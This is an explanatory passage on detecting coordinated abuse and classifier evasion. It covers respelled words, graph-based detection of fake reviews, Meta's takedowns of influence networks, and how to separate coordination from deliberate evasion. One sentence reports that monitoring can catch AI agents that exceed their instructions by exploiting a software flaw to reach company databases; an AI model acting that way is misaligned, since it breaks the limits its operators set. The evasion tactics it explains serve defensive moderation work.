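Customers can send possible cases reported by the system straight to the software their security teams already use for other alerts. Abdullahi suggests assigning a team to respond within seven days. That may be fast enough to investigate a pattern, but Anthropic's report describes one break-in that went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

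Help Net Security reports that the monitoring can also catch AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to reach a company's own databases. In such cases, a pattern across requests does not reveal a human attacker, so an investigator has to consider whether the agent itself is the cause.

### Collecting altered spellings from real posts

On social platforms, people's own posts are a source of spellings that a laboratory might not think of. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from over 18 million sentences. Their system, ANTHRO, groups words that sound alike and differ by only a few letters. For a word $w$, it finds

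$$G(w)=\{w' : S(w')=S(w)\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{Lev}(w,w')\leq d\}$$

Here $S$ is a code for how a word sounds, $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into the other, and $d$ is a chosen limit. The traditional code keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and replaces the remaining sounds with digits. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530, and one change turns the first into the second. Le and colleagues extended the code to recognise symbols that look like letters.

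A moderation team could use the same method to group the respelled words in its log without listing every spelling in advance. The team would have to tune the limits, because a tight limit misses variants and a loose one groups unrelated words. It would also need to read the sentences around the words, because words that sound the same can have different meanings.

Commenters' real alterations differed a lot from those generated by TextBugger, an earlier attack program. When Le and colleagues used TextBugger and ANTHRO to generate variants of more than 3,000 offensive words, 7.1% of TextBugger's variants appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments, compared with 55.7% of ANTHRO's. ANTHRO had an advantage because it took its variants from human writing. Still, a classifier trained only on TextBugger's output would see many spellings that commenters rarely use.

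Le and colleagues also retrained a classifier on the collected spellings. On text that people had altered, its precision, as the paper measured it, was 3% to 14% better than Perspective's. The two are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of retraining. In *NoisyHate*, Ye and Le (2023) later built a test set from altered spellings on social platforms and found that these could still fool classifiers, including Perspective.

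These collections show how people write, but not why. Le and colleagues note that people also change capitals to mock a political party, or repeat letters for emphasis. Someone who does this may not know that a classifier is processing the text.

### Linking accounts on social platforms

A team needs to look beyond wording to find fake reviews, because a language model can write a hundred different reviews of the same product that each seem genuine. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) argue in *TH-GNN* that detectors that use only text miss the coordination behind such reviews. Their system combines the text with the time of each review and a graph linking users to the items they review. Accounts that rate the same few products in a short burst then stand out even if their wording differs.

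The system had an average F1 of 0.870 across five kinds of attack and four research datasets. Against one attack that uses language-model agents, it beat the best text-only method by 10.9 percentage points, and by 11.5 when fake accounts were rarest. None of these results come from a live service.

Grouping related cases to find campaigns predates modern chatbots. *Spam Review Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that used graphs to detect spam on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace in China. The system considered each comment's immediate links as well as its wider context, because spammers kept changing their methods.

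Graphs can also help investigators expand a known case. If two accounts have used the same payment card, or promote the same unusual address, an investigator can look for other accounts that share those details. Rare links are more useful than common ones because few strangers share a payment card, while thousands of students may use the same university network.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says the company acted against a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card fraud. Meta also found about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta thinks their makers were probably letting them age for later use. A text classifier can't detect an account that has posted nothing, but Meta could still find signs of mass production.

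Networks can be much smaller. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports on one with four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, some of which posed as ordinary Americans. The Record describes another Iranian operation, which had about 300 accounts and pages. Meta found it through coordinated behaviour and links to earlier networks. It had begun on X in 2024 and reached Meta's services in the summer of 2025, so a company that sees only its own service may miss the start of a campaign.

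Meta says it acts against influence operations for deception and coordination, whatever opinions the accounts express. This means it doesn't have to judge whether each post is true. It also makes wrongly linking an account to a campaign more serious, because a person can lose an account without having posted anything forbidden. Meta's totals show how many accounts it acted against, but not how many it linked wrongly.

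### Groups that are not campaigns

Most innocent explanations for a group leave traces that an analyst can check:

| Possible explanation | What the analyst would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Shared slang | The word appears for weeks or months, in harmless messages as well as violating ones |
| A news event | Messages begin after the event and come from old and new accounts, mostly in different words |
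| A copied joke | The wording is identical, but the accounts have little else in common and the original is often public |
| A shared template | The format is identical, while the details and purposes differ |

The *Dungeons & Dragons* false alarms are an example of the last of these. Players often paste character statistics in the same format, so hundreds of unrelated people can produce nearly identical messages. In the explicit role-play case, a shared prompt structure was one of the clues that led Anthropic to a coordinated group. The structure was a good reason to investigate, but Anthropic needed evidence about the accounts to establish that they were coordinated.

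Automatic summaries can also create false groups. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a model may misunderstand slang, sarcasm or recent news, and that a cluster's label may not describe everything in it. If an analyst removes 200 accounts because of a label that is right for 180 of them, 20 people lose their accounts by mistake.

A useful check is to compare the suspicious group with other accounts that discussed the same subject at the same time. If half the accounts in both groups opened within the past week, the number of new accounts in the suspicious group may reflect a busy week for sign-ups rather than a campaign.

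Real campaigns can also avoid forming a group. An actor who posts one message an hour would rarely trigger an alarm that requires four in an hour, but would still post 720 in 30 days. The actor can also vary the wording with a language model and spread the messages across accounts of different ages. After years of pressure from Meta, the Russian influence operation Doppelganger added several smaller campaigns with different tactics to its original high-volume one. Meta concludes that its actions make campaigns more expensive but rarely end them.

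A single attempt has no pattern for grouping to find. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding one isolated case of extreme misuse, and an empty search does not prove that nothing happened. The threat in entry 9 of the invented log would never form a group, although it may be the most urgent message there.

### Telling coordination from evasion

Evidence that accounts work together doesn't show that they tried to fool a classifier. Evidence of evasion doesn't show coordination either, since one person can evade a classifier alone.

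| Case | Evidence of coordination | Evidence of deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts A to D in the invented log | Same opening day, advert and contact address | A changed the advert after each block until it passed |
| Keyword requests found by Clio | Many accounts working on the same topic | None in the individual requests, which broke no rules |
| Dormant accounts found by Meta | Mass production | None while the accounts stay silent |
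| One person who respells a threat until it passes | None | A change after each block |
| Many people who quote the same headline | None, although the texts match | None |

A team can test whether an alteration caused a miss by running the plain version through the same version of the classifier. The plain pill advert scored 0.91 and the altered one 0.38, so the respelling caused the miss. If the threat in entry 9 still scores 0.35 with its typing error corrected, the classifier fails to recognise that kind of threat. Even when an alteration did cause the miss, the test doesn't show whether it was deliberate. Account A's repeated changes after each block are the evidence of intent.

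The distinction affects what goes into the training data. The altered pill adverts belong there with the label "violating", because each breaks the rules whoever sends it. The keyword requests that Clio found should not get that label, because it would teach the classifier to flag ordinary marketing work, and the next group of coordinated accounts could ask for something else.
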